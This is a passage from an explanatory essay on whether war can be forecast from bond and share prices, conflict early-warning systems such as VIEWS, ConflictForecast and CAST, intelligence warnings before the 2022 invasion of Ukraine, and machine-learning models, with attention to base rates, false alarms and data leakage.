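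The First World War is the most famous example. Ferguson (2008), in *Earning from History?*, collected weekly bond yields for the main European powers from The Economist. Gavrilo Princip shot the Austrian archduke Franz Ferdinand on 28 June 1914, and Austria-Hungary sent Serbia an ultimatum on 23 July.

| Yield, percent a year | 26 June | 17 July | 24 July | 31 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 3.33 | 3.29 | 3.33 | 3.55 |
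| France | 3.59 | 3.62 | 3.69 | 3.64 |
| Germany | 3.90 | 3.92 | 3.95 | 4.11 |
| Russia | 4.13 | 4.13 | 4.13 | 4.24 |
| Austria-Hungary | 4.71 | 4.94 | 5.00 | 5.13 |

Yields on British, German and Russian bonds hardly moved until the last week before the war. Ferguson concludes that the war was a complete surprise to investors, who were among the best-informed people in the world. The earliest English-language newspaper report he could find linking the Balkan crisis to financial trouble appeared in The Times on 22 July. Shipping insurance rates were the first prices to react, after Austria-Hungary's ultimatum to Serbia.

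Austria-Hungary's bonds are a partial exception. Their yield rose from 4.65 to 4.94 percent in the week before 17 July, several days before the ultimatum. For a bond that pays 4 a year indefinitely, the price would fall from about 86 to 81. Someone in Vienna may have known or guessed what the government was planning, but the yield had also been 4.82 percent in mid-June, before the assassination, so 4.94 percent was not far outside the usual range.

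Ferguson also found that investors had grown calmer over the previous decades. Before 1880, the bonds of the great powers often moved violently on political news, but the crises over Morocco and the Balkans in the ten years before 1914 barely affected the London market. He attributes this partly to a growing supply of money to invest. Investors may also have judged, correctly, that those crises would not lead to a war between the great powers, and then seen July 1914 as another crisis of the same kind.

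Market prices then became unavailable when a forecaster would have needed them most. The Vienna stock exchange closed on 27 July 1914, the day before Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia. Every exchange in continental Europe had closed by 30 July, and London and New York closed the next day. London did not reopen until January 1915. Governments and exchanges are likely to suspend trading in a future crisis too, so a suspension can itself be a late warning.

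Ferguson argues that before the Second World War, investors who remembered the defaults and inflation of 1914 to 1923 began moving their money to safety as soon as they saw a new risk of world war. He describes 1914 as "a bolt from the blue" and 1939 as "long overdue". He suggests, more tentatively, that a world war stops influencing investors after about 25 years. If he is right, bond prices should give the best warnings when the last great war is recent. Chadefaux's finding that forecasts never improved is consistent with this, because each generation would have to learn again.

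Bond yields in the Nordic countries support the idea that people were more alert by then. Historians had generally held that few people there saw the threat of war rising between 1938 and early 1940. The economists Daniel Waldenström and Bruno Frey checked this against the yields on government bonds traded in Copenhagen, Oslo, Helsinki and Stockholm. They used a statistical method that finds when the average level of a series shifts, without any information about historical events. Most of the jumps they discuss fell around major military or political events, which suggests that investors had noticed the danger.

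A forecaster in 1939 could not have used the method in quite this way, because it uses later yields to identify whether a jump lasted. The jumps also followed public events, so they were evidence of how seriously people took the news. Treating a rise in Swedish yields as a forecast of invasion would have been a mistake. The Soviet Union attacked Finland in November 1939 and Germany invaded Denmark and Norway in April 1940, but nobody attacked Sweden.

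Germany's own markets were a poor source of information by then. Strict capital controls made it nearly impossible for a British investor to trade German shares in the 1930s, so foreigners could not easily act on their fears. German bonds still traded in neutral Switzerland, where Frey and Marcel Kucher studied them along with the bonds of Austria, France, Belgium and Switzerland. They found that prices moved clearly when war officially broke out and when countries lost or regained their independence, but not when Germany surrendered in 1945. The reaction to the outbreak suggests that even in 1939 investors had not been certain of war.

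### Why a fall after the outbreak doesn't prove bad forecasting

Chadefaux interpreted the sudden rise in yields after a war begins as a sign that investors had underestimated the risk. Rexer and his co-authors think the rise doesn't necessarily show this. They studied daily prices of government bonds in foreign currencies around 313 outbreaks of armed conflict in 44 countries from 2004 to 2020. They defined an outbreak as the first violent incident between two groups in a country, or a deadly one after an unusually long quiet period. Most were conflicts within countries, involving rebels, drug cartels or attacks on civilians.

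One study compared each country's bonds with those of countries that had no conflict in the data, for 30 days before and after each outbreak of conflict. Across the whole sample, prices didn't change. In the 91 cases that involved government forces, prices fell by an average of 0.7 points on a scale where 100 is the bond's face value, and the fall reached 1.2 points after 15 days. Conflicts between other armed groups and attacks on civilians had no clear effect. This difference makes sense if investors care about whether the government will pay its debts. In a separate test, conflicts involving government forces raised the chance of a debt restructuring by about 4 percentage points 15 months later.

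To judge whether 1.2 points was the right size, Rexer and colleagues calculated what a well-informed investor should have done. In their data, a year of conflict costs a country about 5.8 percent of its output, and a conflict that is active this year has about an 83 percent chance of being active next year. A typical ten-year bond should therefore be worth about 1.8 points less in a country at war than in a similar country at peace. The price should fall by:

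Fall = (chance of conflict after the news − chance before the news) × 1.8

The average country had conflict in 14 percent of years. An investor who knew this and then learned for certain that a conflict had begun would raise its probability from 14 to 100 percent, so the price should fall by 0.86 × 1.8, or about 1.55 points. The price fell by only 14 percent of that amount on the first day, 54 percent after five days and 76 percent after 15 days. Investors seem to have learned from the news over about two weeks. News coverage of the conflicts involving governments levelled off at about the same time as the prices.

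The formula also shows that a fall in the bond's price when conflict breaks out does not prove investors forecast badly. Suppose they correctly put the chance of conflict at 14 percent in each of 100 situations. In 14 of them conflict breaks out, and the bond loses 1.55 points each time. In the other 86 the danger passes, and the bond gains 0.14 × 1.8, or 0.25 points, each time. The losses and gains each total about 22 points, so investors were right on average. But a researcher who looks only at the 14 conflicts finds a sharp fall every time. The price would stay the same at the outbreak only if investors had already been certain of conflict.

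To show that investors are too optimistic, a researcher would need to include periods when prices signalled danger but no war followed. Studies of economic signals before famous wars leave out the same kind of periods. Chadefaux's evidence could also arise because governments may prevent the wars they see coming, so the wars that do occur are mainly unexpected.

Rexer and colleagues did find that investors knew something about the risks. In countries with no recent conflict, prices fell by 1.3 to 1.7 points, while in countries that had been at war throughout the previous ten years they hardly moved. Turkish bonds dropped when the Turkish government first fought the Islamic State group in 2015, but later clashes had no visible effect. Prices also fell less when a conflict had received more news coverage in the weeks before it began.

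Investors also reacted to location. Conflicts that started within 25 miles of the capital lowered prices by almost 2 points, compared with about half a point for those further away. All this suggests that investors pay attention to war. They seem to judge the general level of risk fairly well but can't tell when the fighting will start.

Bond prices can reflect the risk of conflict correctly and still not help a forecaster predict when one will start. In the sample as a whole, prices were flat in the weeks before the first violence. Investors who had correctly put the risk at 14 percent would still have given no signal that a conflict would begin the following week. However, most of these outbreaks were fights between non-state groups or attacks on civilians, which do not require an army to mass on a border for months beforehand. Wars between states often have a longer public build-up, so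 bonds may give more warning of them than this finding suggests.

### Threats and the state that makes them

*Wars, threats, and the sovereign bond market* (Federle, Greenwood and colleagues, 2026) presents an index of government bonds in foreign currencies, built from over 300,000 monthly prices since 1822 and covering more than 90 countries. Wars on a country's own territory caused sharp losses on its bonds and made default more likely. Military threats, which may come long before a war, also lowered bond prices in the threatened state, but not in the state that made the threat.

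It is hard to use bonds to spot an attacker, because the attacker's bonds may look like those of any country at peace. A worldwide search for falling government bonds will find likely victims, along with many countries that have ordinary budget problems. Investors have reason to treat the two sides differently, since the fighting often takes place in the threatened country, the threatening state is often stronger, and most threats end without a war.

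Even a fall in the threatened country's bond prices is ambiguous, because a threat may be partly intended to make that country's borrowing more expensive. Federle and colleagues describe this as a form of economic coercion. A government can cause such damage without planning to attack, and unless investors can tell whether it is bluffing, bond prices will be similar either way.

Austria-Hungary in 1914 and Russia in 2022 were exceptions, since assets in the attacking country lost value before the attack. Investors had reason to fear that Russia would fight for Serbia in 1914, and that Western governments would impose the severe sanctions they were promising in 2022. A fall in the threatening state's own bonds or shares may therefore be a better sign of war than a fall in the victim's, because it suggests that investors expect the threat to lead to a damaging war or sanctions. Two cases are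 too few to establish this.

Other recent evidence also suggests that threats matter more than fighting. *Geopolitical risk and emerging market sovereign risk premia* (Gamboa-Estrada and Romero, 2026) covers 13 emerging economies from 2005 to 2025. It compares their bond spreads and the prices of credit default swaps, which insure investors against a government's default, with Dario Caldara and Matteo Iacoviello's index of how often ten leading newspapers write about geopolitical danger. Spreads rose more when newspapers wrote about threats of war than when they wrote about actual attacks. Gamboa-Estrada and Romero think this may be because investors anticipate events.

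The index is a single worldwide figure, so the study does not show that investors could tell which country was in danger. The index also measures what newspapers have already printed. The effect was larger after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, so a rise in spreads that would have been unusual in 2015 may now follow an ordinary diplomatic quarrel. This matters when setting a warning threshold.

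Wars elsewhere also affect a country's bonds. Boston University's *Rising oil prices and developing country debt* (2026) found a clear statistical link between developing countries' trade in petroleum and the change in their bond spreads in the three weeks after the attack on Iran. A country's spreads could therefore widen because its oil bill had gone up, even if nobody was threatening it. A forecaster can partly correct for this by comparing the country with others that import about as much oil.

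Some of the most dangerous places have no government bonds useful for forecasting war. Iran has none trading on international markets, and Taiwan's government owes almost nothing to foreigners. Local banks and insurers hold most of Taiwan's bonds and have few other places to invest. Rexer and his co-authors point out that many of the world's most fragile states are missing from their data because they cannot borrow on international markets.

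### What share prices add

Share prices are available for Taiwan and many other countries, but they are harder to interpret because they reflect companies' expected profits, which depend on much besides war. The chipmaker TSMC makes up over a third of Taiwan's main share index, so demand for chips can push the index to record highs while the military danger grows. War also raises the profits of some companies, such as arms makers and oil companies far from the fighting.

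Worldwide share prices are even less informative. Rexer and his co-authors note that an earlier study by Massimo Guidolin and Eliana La Ferrara found that conflicts tended to raise share prices, without a clear explanation of why. Most wars are too small to affect the profits of the world's largest companies, so distant investors can reasonably ignore even a border war that would destroy the economies of both countries fighting it.

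*The Pricing of Geopolitical Tensions over a Century* (2026), by Andrei Gonçalves, Alessandro Melone and Andrea Ricciardi, uses newspapers to measure the fear of war over a much longer period. It compares an index of articles about threats, such as military build-ups, with an index of articles about events, such as the start of a war. The threat index closely tracks the extra return that investors demand for holding risky assets. Investors pay less for shares when threats are in the news, and earn more on average afterwards.

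According to *Exploring a century of global conflicts and their impact on financial assets* (Fisher College of Business), companies also invested less in buildings and machinery in the quarters after the threat index rose. High readings helped predict major economic disasters, but these include depressions as well as wars, so this is only indirect evidence that the index can forecast war.

*War Discourse and Disaster Premium* (Hirshleifer, Mai and Pukthuanthong, 2025) analysed 7 million New York Times articles from 160 years and found that American shares did better than usual after periods with more discussion of war. In an out-of-sample test, forecasts of returns that used this discussion had squared errors 1.35 percent smaller than forecasts that assumed an average return. That is a large improvement by the standards of share-price forecasting, but it leaves nearly all of the movement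 in returns unexplained.

The extra return could compensate investors for a real risk, or it could arise because investors overreact to the news and then calm down. In either case, share prices fall when newspapers write more about war, and usually rise afterwards because the feared disaster doesn't happen. A forecaster who treated every such fall as a warning would raise many false alarms.

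## The record of conflict early-warning projects

Bond and share prices move for many reasons besides fear of war. Conflict early-warning systems forecast only political violence, publishing regular estimates of where it will break out or get worse. They cover peaceful countries as well as violent ones, so researchers can count both false alarms and successes.

| Project | Who runs it | What it forecasts | Main inputs | How far ahead |
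|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Instability Task Force | American academics with CIA funding | Civil war, genocide, state collapse, the fall of a democracy | Type of government, infant mortality, discrimination, wars next door | Two years |
| Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS) | DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, from 2007 | Rebellion, insurgency, ethnic violence, domestic and international crises | News reports that software sorts into types of event | Months |
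| Global Conflict Risk Index | The European Commission | Violent conflict inside countries | About two dozen yearly indicators of politics, society and the economy | One to four years |
| VIEWS | Uppsala University and PRIO | Battle deaths by country and by 55 km square | Past violence, development, climate, geography, political institutions | Up to three years |
| ConflictForecast | Hannes Mueller, Christopher Rauh and colleagues | The chance and intensity of violence | Past violence and the topics of over 6 million news reports | Three and 12 months |
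| Conflict Alert System (CAST) | ACLED, an organisation that records political violence | The number of violent events by province | Recent violence, protests, peace agreements, population, infant mortality | Six periods of four weeks |

Only ICEWS set out to forecast crises between states as a separate kind of event. The Task Force and the European index deal with violence inside countries. Mueller, Rauh and Seimon write in *Introducing a global dataset on conflict forecasts and news topics* (2024) that ConflictForecast does not predict invasions of one country by another. VIEWS and CAST count deaths or attacks in wars between states, but they forecast them for a place, not a pair of countries, so a higher forecast for India could reflect conflict with Pakistan or with rebels at home.

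### How 80 percent accuracy can mean 13 false alarms

Goldstone, Bates and colleagues (2010) presented the Task Force's best-known model in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*. They matched each of 117 outbreaks of instability between 1955 and 2003 with three stable country-years from the same region and year. Using four variables observed two years before the outbreak, the model classified about 80 percent of both groups correctly. The type of government was the strongest predictor. Partial democracies with bitter, winner-take-all factions had over 30 times the odds of instability of full autocracies. Neural networks, which had helped Beck, King and Zeng forecast disputes between states, did not do substantially better.

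Goldstone and colleagues then tested the model as if it had been used every year from 1995 to 2004, re-estimating it each time with only earlier data. They treated a risk score in the top fifth of countries as a warning.

| | Warning | No warning |
|---|---|---|
| Instability began two years later | 18 | 3 |
| The country stayed stable | 233 | 992 |

The analyst would have caught 18 of 21 outbreaks and classified 81 percent of all cases correctly. But only 7 percent of the warnings would have been right, or 13 false alarms for each correct one. Predicting stability everywhere, every year, would have been right 98 percent of the time but missed all 21 outbreaks.

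In the matched sample, the model's error rates were almost the same, but a much larger share of its warnings were correct. It correctly flagged about 94 outbreaks and wrongly flagged about 64 stable cases, a precision of 59 percent. Precision was higher because Goldstone and colleagues had made outbreaks a quarter of the sample, whereas they were 1.7 percent of the cases the imaginary analyst faced. Flagging only the riskiest tenth of countries would have helped the analyst a little, catching 14 outbreaks with about eight false alarms for each.

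The test was also easier than real use would be. The analyst's yearly estimates relied on earlier data, but Goldstone and colleagues had picked the four facts by looking at the whole period up to 2003, so nobody in 1994 could have had that model. PoliSciData's *Political Instability Prediction Model's Accuracy Declined After 2004*, a summary of a later re-examination, reports that accuracy fell significantly after the original test period and that the Arab uprisings explain only part of the fall.

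The model also gives little indication of when an outbreak will happen. It was slightly more accurate with data from one year before an outbreak, and still classified 75 percent of cases correctly with data from four years before. A country on the list in 2000 would therefore probably have been on it in 1998 too. Almost half the countries that entered the riskiest tenth had an outbreak within five years, which is useful to an aid agency with a five-year plan but much less useful to an embassy deciding whether to evacuate this month.

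Scores of about 80 percent recur throughout the field. The developers of ICEWS aimed for 80 percent and reported reaching it in tests on past years. Slides by Parus Analytics, political scientist Philip Schrodt's firm, give the Task Force's forecasts an AUC of roughly 80 percent and put the best human forecasters at a similar level to the Task Force and ICEWS. A report by the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) says such scores led some people to ask whether models should replace expert judgement. As with Marwala's network, an 80 percent score does not show how many false alarms to expect, because it does not depend on how rare the event is.

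### The rule that next month will resemble this one

The simple forecast that nothing will change is hard for any of these systems to beat, because 87 percent of the monthly country records in the data behind VIEWS show no conflict deaths, and a peaceful month is usually followed by another.

ACLED publishes enough data to compare CAST with a simple rule that uses each month's total as the forecast for the next. For April 2025, CAST forecast 14,267 violent events worldwide, and 542 more took place, a gap of 4 percent (ACLED, 2025). For May it forecast 14,583, and 1,184 more took place, a gap of 8 percent. Using April's actual total of 14,809 as the forecast for May would have been 958 events too low, a gap of 6.5 percent, which is slightly smaller than CAST's. A single month proves little about the system as a whole. Errors in different places also cancel out in the world total. In April,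 CAST forecast too little violence in Yemen, Palestine and Ukraine and too much in Sudan and Syria.

ConflictForecast has been tested more fully. Mueller and colleagues grouped countries by deaths per million people and checked whether the model could predict, three months ahead, that a country would move to a higher or lower group. Of 23,890 cases since 2010, 1,345 were escalations and 1,201 were de-escalations. The last column and bottom row of the table below are calculated from their figures.

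| | Past violence and news | News only | Rule of no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalations predicted | 71% | 82% | 0% |
| De-escalations predicted | 7% | 19% | 0% |
| Unchanged cases predicted | 87% | 52% | 100% |
| All cases predicted correctly | 82% | 52% | 89% |

The no-change rule has the best total but would never have given a warning. The main model correctly predicted most escalations but made about 2,800 errors in countries where nothing changed. If most of those errors were false warnings of escalation, roughly one in four of the model's escalation warnings was right. The model's squared error in predicting the size of the violence was about half that of the no-change rule for countries with medium levels of fighting. It was only slightly smaller in the most violent cases, and larger where there was very little violence, because the model tends to predict some deaths where none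 occur.

### The VIEWS competitions

The VIEWS team has twice invited other researchers to compete on the same task. In the first competition, entrants forecast changes in the number of conflict deaths in Africa, including for the six months from October 2020, which had not happened yet. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2025) report in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* that a forecast of no change beat most of the models on common measures of error. PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition* similarly reports that researchers have become much better at predicting that a war or a peace will continue, but that sophisticated models still predict changes in violence poorly.

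The result also reflects the scoring, because average error favours cautious forecasts. Suppose one country will certainly lose ten people next month, and another has a 1 percent chance of losing 1,000 and a 99 percent chance of losing nobody. The average is ten deaths in both cases, but a government would need to hear about the second country much more urgently. The next challenge therefore required a probability for each possible death toll. Thirteen teams used data up to April 2024 to submit 24 sets of forecasts for July 2024 to June 2025. The organisers locked the forecasts before the period began, so nobody could tune a model to the events being forecast.

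The benchmark was a rule called Conflictology, named after climatology in weather forecasting. It uses a country's recent months as the range of what could happen next. According to PRIO, Conflictology led the rankings for both countries and small areas of Africa and the Middle East in February 2025, when the forecast year was more than half over.

According to PRIO, the model in Randahl and Vegelius (2024), *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models*, came a close second at the country level. A Markov model treats a country as being in one of a few conditions, such as peace or conflict, and estimates how often countries pass from one to another. The ranking was interim, and because deaths were so concentrated in a few wars, a bad month in one of them could change the order. Still, on forecasts made before the events, no model had by then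 beaten a rule that uses no theory, news or economic data.

Wars differ so much in size that a single country can largely determine a forecasting model's score. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025), which tests a newer model against VIEWS, reports 57,166 deaths in Ukraine between August 2024 and July 2025, over three times as many as in Israel and Palestine, the next highest. Researchers often take the logarithm of death counts to keep the largest war from determining the score.

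Researchers also differ on how far ahead such models can usefully forecast. VIEWS publishes forecasts up to three years ahead. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) tests a rival method against VIEWS over four six-month periods in 2022 and 2023. It limits its forecasts to six months ahead, on the grounds that three months may be too short for a warning system and 12 probably exceed the limits of reliable prediction.

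PRIO (2025) also reports that VIEWS correctly named seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six of ten in 2023. These scores are higher than they would be if wars were short, because most of the deadliest wars in one year were already under way the year before. The fair comparison is with the score from repeating the previous year's list, which PRIO doesn't give.

### Outbreaks in peaceful places

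Recent violence is the strongest input in most of these systems, but it is absent in countries that have long been at peace, where a warning would be most useful. ConflictForecast's main model predicts outbreaks of armed conflict within the next 12 months. Across all outbreaks, including renewed fighting in countries with a recent war, over 80 percent of its warnings were right at a threshold that caught more than half the outbreaks. In countries with at least five years of peace, only about 20 percent of its warnings were right at a threshold that caught 20 percent of the outbreaks.

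That is still several times better than the base rate, which is a few percent. News data helps most here. A second ConflictForecast model uses only the topics of news reports, not a country's history, so its risk estimate can jump when the press starts to write about soldiers and protests. It is less accurate overall but can be more accurate than the main model on the few highest warnings for peaceful countries. The team also updates it in the first week of the month, while the main model needs death counts that arrive around the 20th.

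*Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025) describes the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Its model, one of the better entries in the VIEWS challenge for small areas, gives zero deaths as the most likely outcome for all but the most violent map squares. The model predicts where violence will occur better than when. It missed serious violence in one square in Cameroon, near the Nigerian border, because that square looked just like others nearby where little happened.

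A war between two states that have been at peace for decades is even harder to forecast, because a model has no earlier fighting between them to learn from and no neighbouring map square where violence has already begun.

### What economic and trade data added

The projects have tested economic data many times, mostly with disappointing results. In the mid-1990s, the Task Force's first widely reported model used only infant mortality, democracy and openness to trade. Countries that traded little were more likely to fail. The 2010 model leaves out trade. Goldstone and colleagues also tested inflation, recession, public debt and dependence on oil exports, but none was statistically significant once the model included its four chosen variables.

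Income per head did predict instability in a rival set of variables, which Fearon and Laitin had used to explain civil war, but on the same data that set identified 71 percent of outbreaks, compared with 82 percent for the Task Force's model. The Task Force's model reflects economic conditions only indirectly, through infant mortality, which is a good measure of how poor and badly governed a country is. A country at the 75th percentile for infant mortality had nearly seven times the odds of instability of one at the 25th. Because infant mortality changes very slowly, it can help identify fragile countries but cannot help predict when instability will begin.

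ACLED's *CAST methodology* lists no trade, price or financial data among its inputs. ConflictForecast relies on text instead, partly because Mueller and Rauh found that commodity prices hardly helped. The European index includes openness to trade among its yearly indicators, alongside income, unemployment and inequality, as part of a general picture of a country's vulnerability.

These tests all concern violence inside countries, where the economic question is whether poverty or a price shock drives people to rebel. They don't show whether unusual grain purchases or a sudden fall in trade with one neighbour could help predict an invasion, because none of the projects has included such data in its model.

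### The projects before four recent attacks

Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, most of these systems covered other regions or other kinds of violence. Hegre, who leads VIEWS, describes the pilot that had been running since July 2018 as an effort to cover Africa (Hegre 2024). ConflictForecast covered Ukraine but did not aim to forecast invasions. Because there had been fighting in eastern Ukraine since 2014, any model that relied on recent violence would have rated the country as dangerous every month for eight years. That rating would have been correct, but it would not have helped to predict the invasion.

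The databases that feed such models also understated conflict between states. La Vie des idées, a French online journal, reports that the Conflict Barometer of the Heidelberg Institute for International Conflict Research had rated the conflict between Russia and Ukraine 2 out of 5, in the "non-violent" range. It adds that PRIO's dataset had recorded Russia's 2008 intervention in Georgia as a civil war between Georgia and South Ossetia. A model trained on that record would have treated the war as a separatist conflict and missed the evidence that Russia was ready to send its army across a border.

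India began strikes on Pakistan on 7 May 2025, two weeks after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, and *Security Incident Report* (2025) records a ceasefire on 10 May. CAST's watch list for May had named Russia and Ukraine; Israel, Lebanon and Palestine; Syria; Yemen; and Sudan, but not India. ACLED (2025) then listed India among the countries where CAST had most underestimated the violence in May, and added it to the watch list for June.

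A system that learns from recent violence will tend to add a country to its list just after the danger has peaked. The lists show only a few places of concern, though, and CAST did forecast some violence in both India and Pakistan, as it does every month. ConflictForecast would have had trouble counting the episode as armed conflict, because its threshold is half a death per million inhabitants in a month. In India that means over 700 deaths, many more than the fighting killed there.

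The June list did not include Iran, which Israel attacked on 13 June. It did include Israel, but together with Lebanon and Palestine, where Israel was already fighting.

The VIEWS forecast for 2026, published in late 2025, did not place Iran among the ten countries with the highest expected death tolls. Burkina Faso was tenth, with 1,200 expected deaths. Readers of the ranking therefore got no warning of the attack on Iran by the United States and Israel on 28 February 2026. VIEWS may still have considered a war possible, because the ranking was based on expected deaths. A 20 percent chance of a war that would kill 5,000 people in Iran would have added only 1,000 deaths to the country's expected total, which might still have been too low for the list.

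ACLED's analysts did much better than its model, CAST. In a briefing before the war, they called the risk "exceptionally high", though they did not consider war certain. They cited the American military build-up and the heavy concessions Washington was demanding, neither of which CAST takes as an input.

### The intelligence warning about Ukraine

American and British intelligence on Ukraine in 2021 and 2022 is a good standard of comparison because it was early, specific and right. It came from satellite images of Russian troops and intercepted communications. In early December 2021, almost 12 weeks before the invasion, American officials told reporters that Russia was planning an offensive for early 2022 with as many as 175,000 troops. In late January they said that Russia had moved supplies of blood towards the border, one of the signs KGB officers had looked for in the West during Operation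 RYaN.

The public could follow most of this, and forecasters responded to it gradually. On Metaculus' *Ukraine Conflict* (2022), a page on a website where volunteers forecast world events, the estimated chance of an invasion in 2022 moved as follows:

| Date | Chance of invasion |
|---|---|
| 12 December 2021 | 35 percent |
| 18 January 2022 | 52 percent |
| 12 February 2022 | 65 percent |
| 19 February 2022 | 75 percent |

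The volunteer forecasters were well ahead of the Moscow share index, which implied a roughly 37 to 54 percent chance of invasion on 22 February. But they did not consider an invasion more likely than not until mid-January, six weeks after the American warning.

Many specialists doubted that Russia would invade Ukraine in 2022. *Utility-based predictions of military escalation* surveys what experts wrote the winter before and finds that the doubters mostly argued from the costs to Russia, its people and its regime. They gave too little weight to the regime's growing appetite for risk and to how poorly it processed information about Ukrainian and Western views and policies. French intelligence made a similar mistake. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, said afterwards that it had thought conquering Ukraine would be monstrously expensive and that Russia had other options.

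Thoenig's trade model uses the same reasoning to give Russia and Ukraine a 94 percent chance of a peaceful settlement. The costs of war were real, and the experts estimated some of them quite well, but they wrongly assumed that Vladimir Putin was weighing the same things. Troop deployments and intercepted orders are better evidence of what a leader is weighing, because they show how a government is acting on its beliefs.

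Intelligence warnings also have weaknesses. Russia massed troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021 without invading, so a warning based on troop movements alone would have been a false alarm less than a year before the invasion. American officials correctly predicted the attack, but many wrongly expected Kyiv to fall within days. Most importantly, governments don't publish the warnings that came to nothing, so outsiders can't work out how often intelligence warnings are false. The statistical projects have faults too, but their false-alarm rates are much easier to judge.

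### What users did with the forecasts

The main customers for these forecasts are foreign ministries and aid agencies. Britain's Foreign Office helped to pay for the version of VIEWS that forecasts death counts instead of a yes or no, according to ViEWS (2022). It also helped to pay for ConflictForecast's small-area forecasts. The German foreign ministry funded the VIEWS challenge. The European Union uses the Global Conflict Risk Index as a first filter, and officials and regional experts then look more closely at the countries it ranks highest.

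Hegre and colleagues write that organisations such as the United Nations now show VIEWS forecasts alongside their other information. Users may try to stop a conflict from escalating, but Hegre and colleagues think it is more realistic to try to soften its consequences. A system that mainly predicts the continuation of current wars is useful for that purpose because an agency that feeds people in Sudan, for example, needs to know whether next year will be as bad as this one. The VIEWS team has since extended this work with a project on the number of people in need of aid, which PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026) describes.

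Forecasts of new conflicts are harder to act on. For floods and droughts, aid agencies have schemes that release money automatically when a forecast passes an agreed level. Only about 20 percent of predicted new conflicts occur, so a fixed trigger like this would mostly release money for crises that did not happen. A paper from the Anticipation Hub (2022), a network for this kind of early action, considers how to use conflict forecasts without a fixed trigger and recommends forecasting risk rather than events.

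The Task Force's test produced 251 warnings over ten years, or about 25 countries a year, of which about two went on to have serious trouble. A ministry could ask its embassies in 25 countries to look more closely, but it would struggle to send mediators to them all.

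## What machine learning and language models add

Machine learning might get more out of the data that forecasters already have. A machine-learning program works out its own formula from examples instead of applying one that a researcher wrote. It could combine many weak indicators into one estimate of risk, or turn text such as old newspapers into numbers. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also read the news about a crisis and estimate the probability of war, as a human forecaster would. Success at one of these tasks is little evidence of success at the others, because they use different data and fail in different ways.

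### Flexible models against simple ones

A logit model gives each indicator a fixed weight and adds up the results. More flexible methods can learn that an indicator matters only under certain conditions. A random forest, for example, averages the predictions of hundreds of decision trees, each of which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no tests. It could learn that a surge in grain imports signals a higher risk of war only when the importing country has troops on a contested border.

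Beck, King and Zeng's neural network was an early attempt to exploit such patterns and correctly predicted 17 percent of disputes. A conventional logit model predicted none, according to *What can we Learn from Predictive Modeling?* (2016), which lists few later attempts to predict conflict between states. In one, from 2007, Michael Ward and two co-authors used a more elaborate statistical model, which outperformed a standard logit model in out-of-sample tests.

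Civil wars are more common than wars between states, and several studies have claimed that flexible models predict them almost perfectly. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) checked these claims in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*. They found 12 papers that predicted civil war, tested the model on separate data and published their full code and data. Four of the 12 contained errors that made the results look too good, and these were the only four that claimed flexible models did better than logit. Correcting the errors removed the advantage in three of the papers and reduced it from 0.14 to 0.01 AUC in the fourth.

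All four errors were forms of leakage, which happens when a model learns from information that a real forecaster would not have. One common form arises when researchers fill gaps in their data, such as a missing GDP figure, before they separate the training cases from the test cases. The filled-in values can then include information from the test cases. Marwala's network had a related problem, because it could be trained on one year of a dispute and tested on another year of the same dispute. Kapoor and Narayanan found the four errors by examining the code, and readers could not have found them from the papers alone.

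*Nonlinear Dynamic Models of Conflict via Multiplexed Interaction Networks* (2019) reports that a flexible model of local conflict did modestly better than a regression that used only the previous year's number of violent events. The flexible model classified 96 percent of cases correctly, compared with 95 percent for the regression. For places that had just changed from peace to conflict or back, it was right 55 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent. A six-point gain would be useful in forecasting wars between states, but those wars give a model far fewer examples than recurring local violence does.

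### Too few wars to learn from

Clauset's list of 95 interstate wars covers about 180 years, but detailed monthly trade data exist for only the last few decades. A model trained on such data has perhaps a dozen wars to learn from.

*Catching the trigger*, from the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, shows that a forecasting model can have far more indicators than there are wars. It describes each pair of countries in each month from 1995 to 2014 with 279 features. Eleven are facts that change slowly, and the other 268 are monthly counts of news events from the ICEWS project. The models predict militarized disputes, which are fairly common. Wars are much rarer, with only about ten expected in 20 years at Clauset's average rate.

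Suppose none of the 279 features had any connection with war, and each looked unusual in a random 10 percent of months. A given feature would then have about a 1.3 percent chance of looking unusual before at least four of the ten wars. Three or four of the 279 would do so by luck, and their unusual readings would seem at least four times as common before wars as at other times. A flexible model can also combine features, so it would find many more such coincidences.

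Testing a model on so few cases is just as hard. Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined a civil war model that had an AUC of 0.85 on test data with only 11 outbreaks. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.66 (mediocre) to 0.95 (excellent), and the model was not significantly better than the simpler models it was compared with. By a similar calculation, a model that caught seven of ten wars could have a true detection rate between about 35 and 93 percent. Nine of the 12 papers gave no measure of uncertainty when they compared models. Faster computers and more indicators don't solve this problem, because they don't provide more wars to test on.

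### Scanning every product in every country

The detector based on the gravity model looked for falls in trade between pairs of countries. A forecaster looking for stockpiling would instead scan individual products, because an attacker might buy unusual amounts of diesel, blood plasma or tyres. The international customs classification has about 5,000 product codes, so monthly data for 200 countries would give 12 million readings a year. A program that wrongly flagged 1 percent of them would produce 120,000 false flags a year, or about 230,000 for every new interstate war.

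Raising the threshold removes fewer false flags than it would if errors followed a bell curve. With bell-curve errors, a forecaster who flagged only surprises expected once in a million readings would get 12 false flags a year. The real number would be higher, because a small country's imports of a single product can rise a hundredfold in a month when one airliner or power-station turbine arrives.

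It helps more to reduce the number of readings:

| What the forecaster scans | Readings a year | False flags at 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 products in 200 countries | 12,000,000 | 120,000 |
| 50 groups of related goods in 200 countries | 120,000 | 1,200 |
| 50 groups in 40 countries with a serious rival | 24,000 | 240 |

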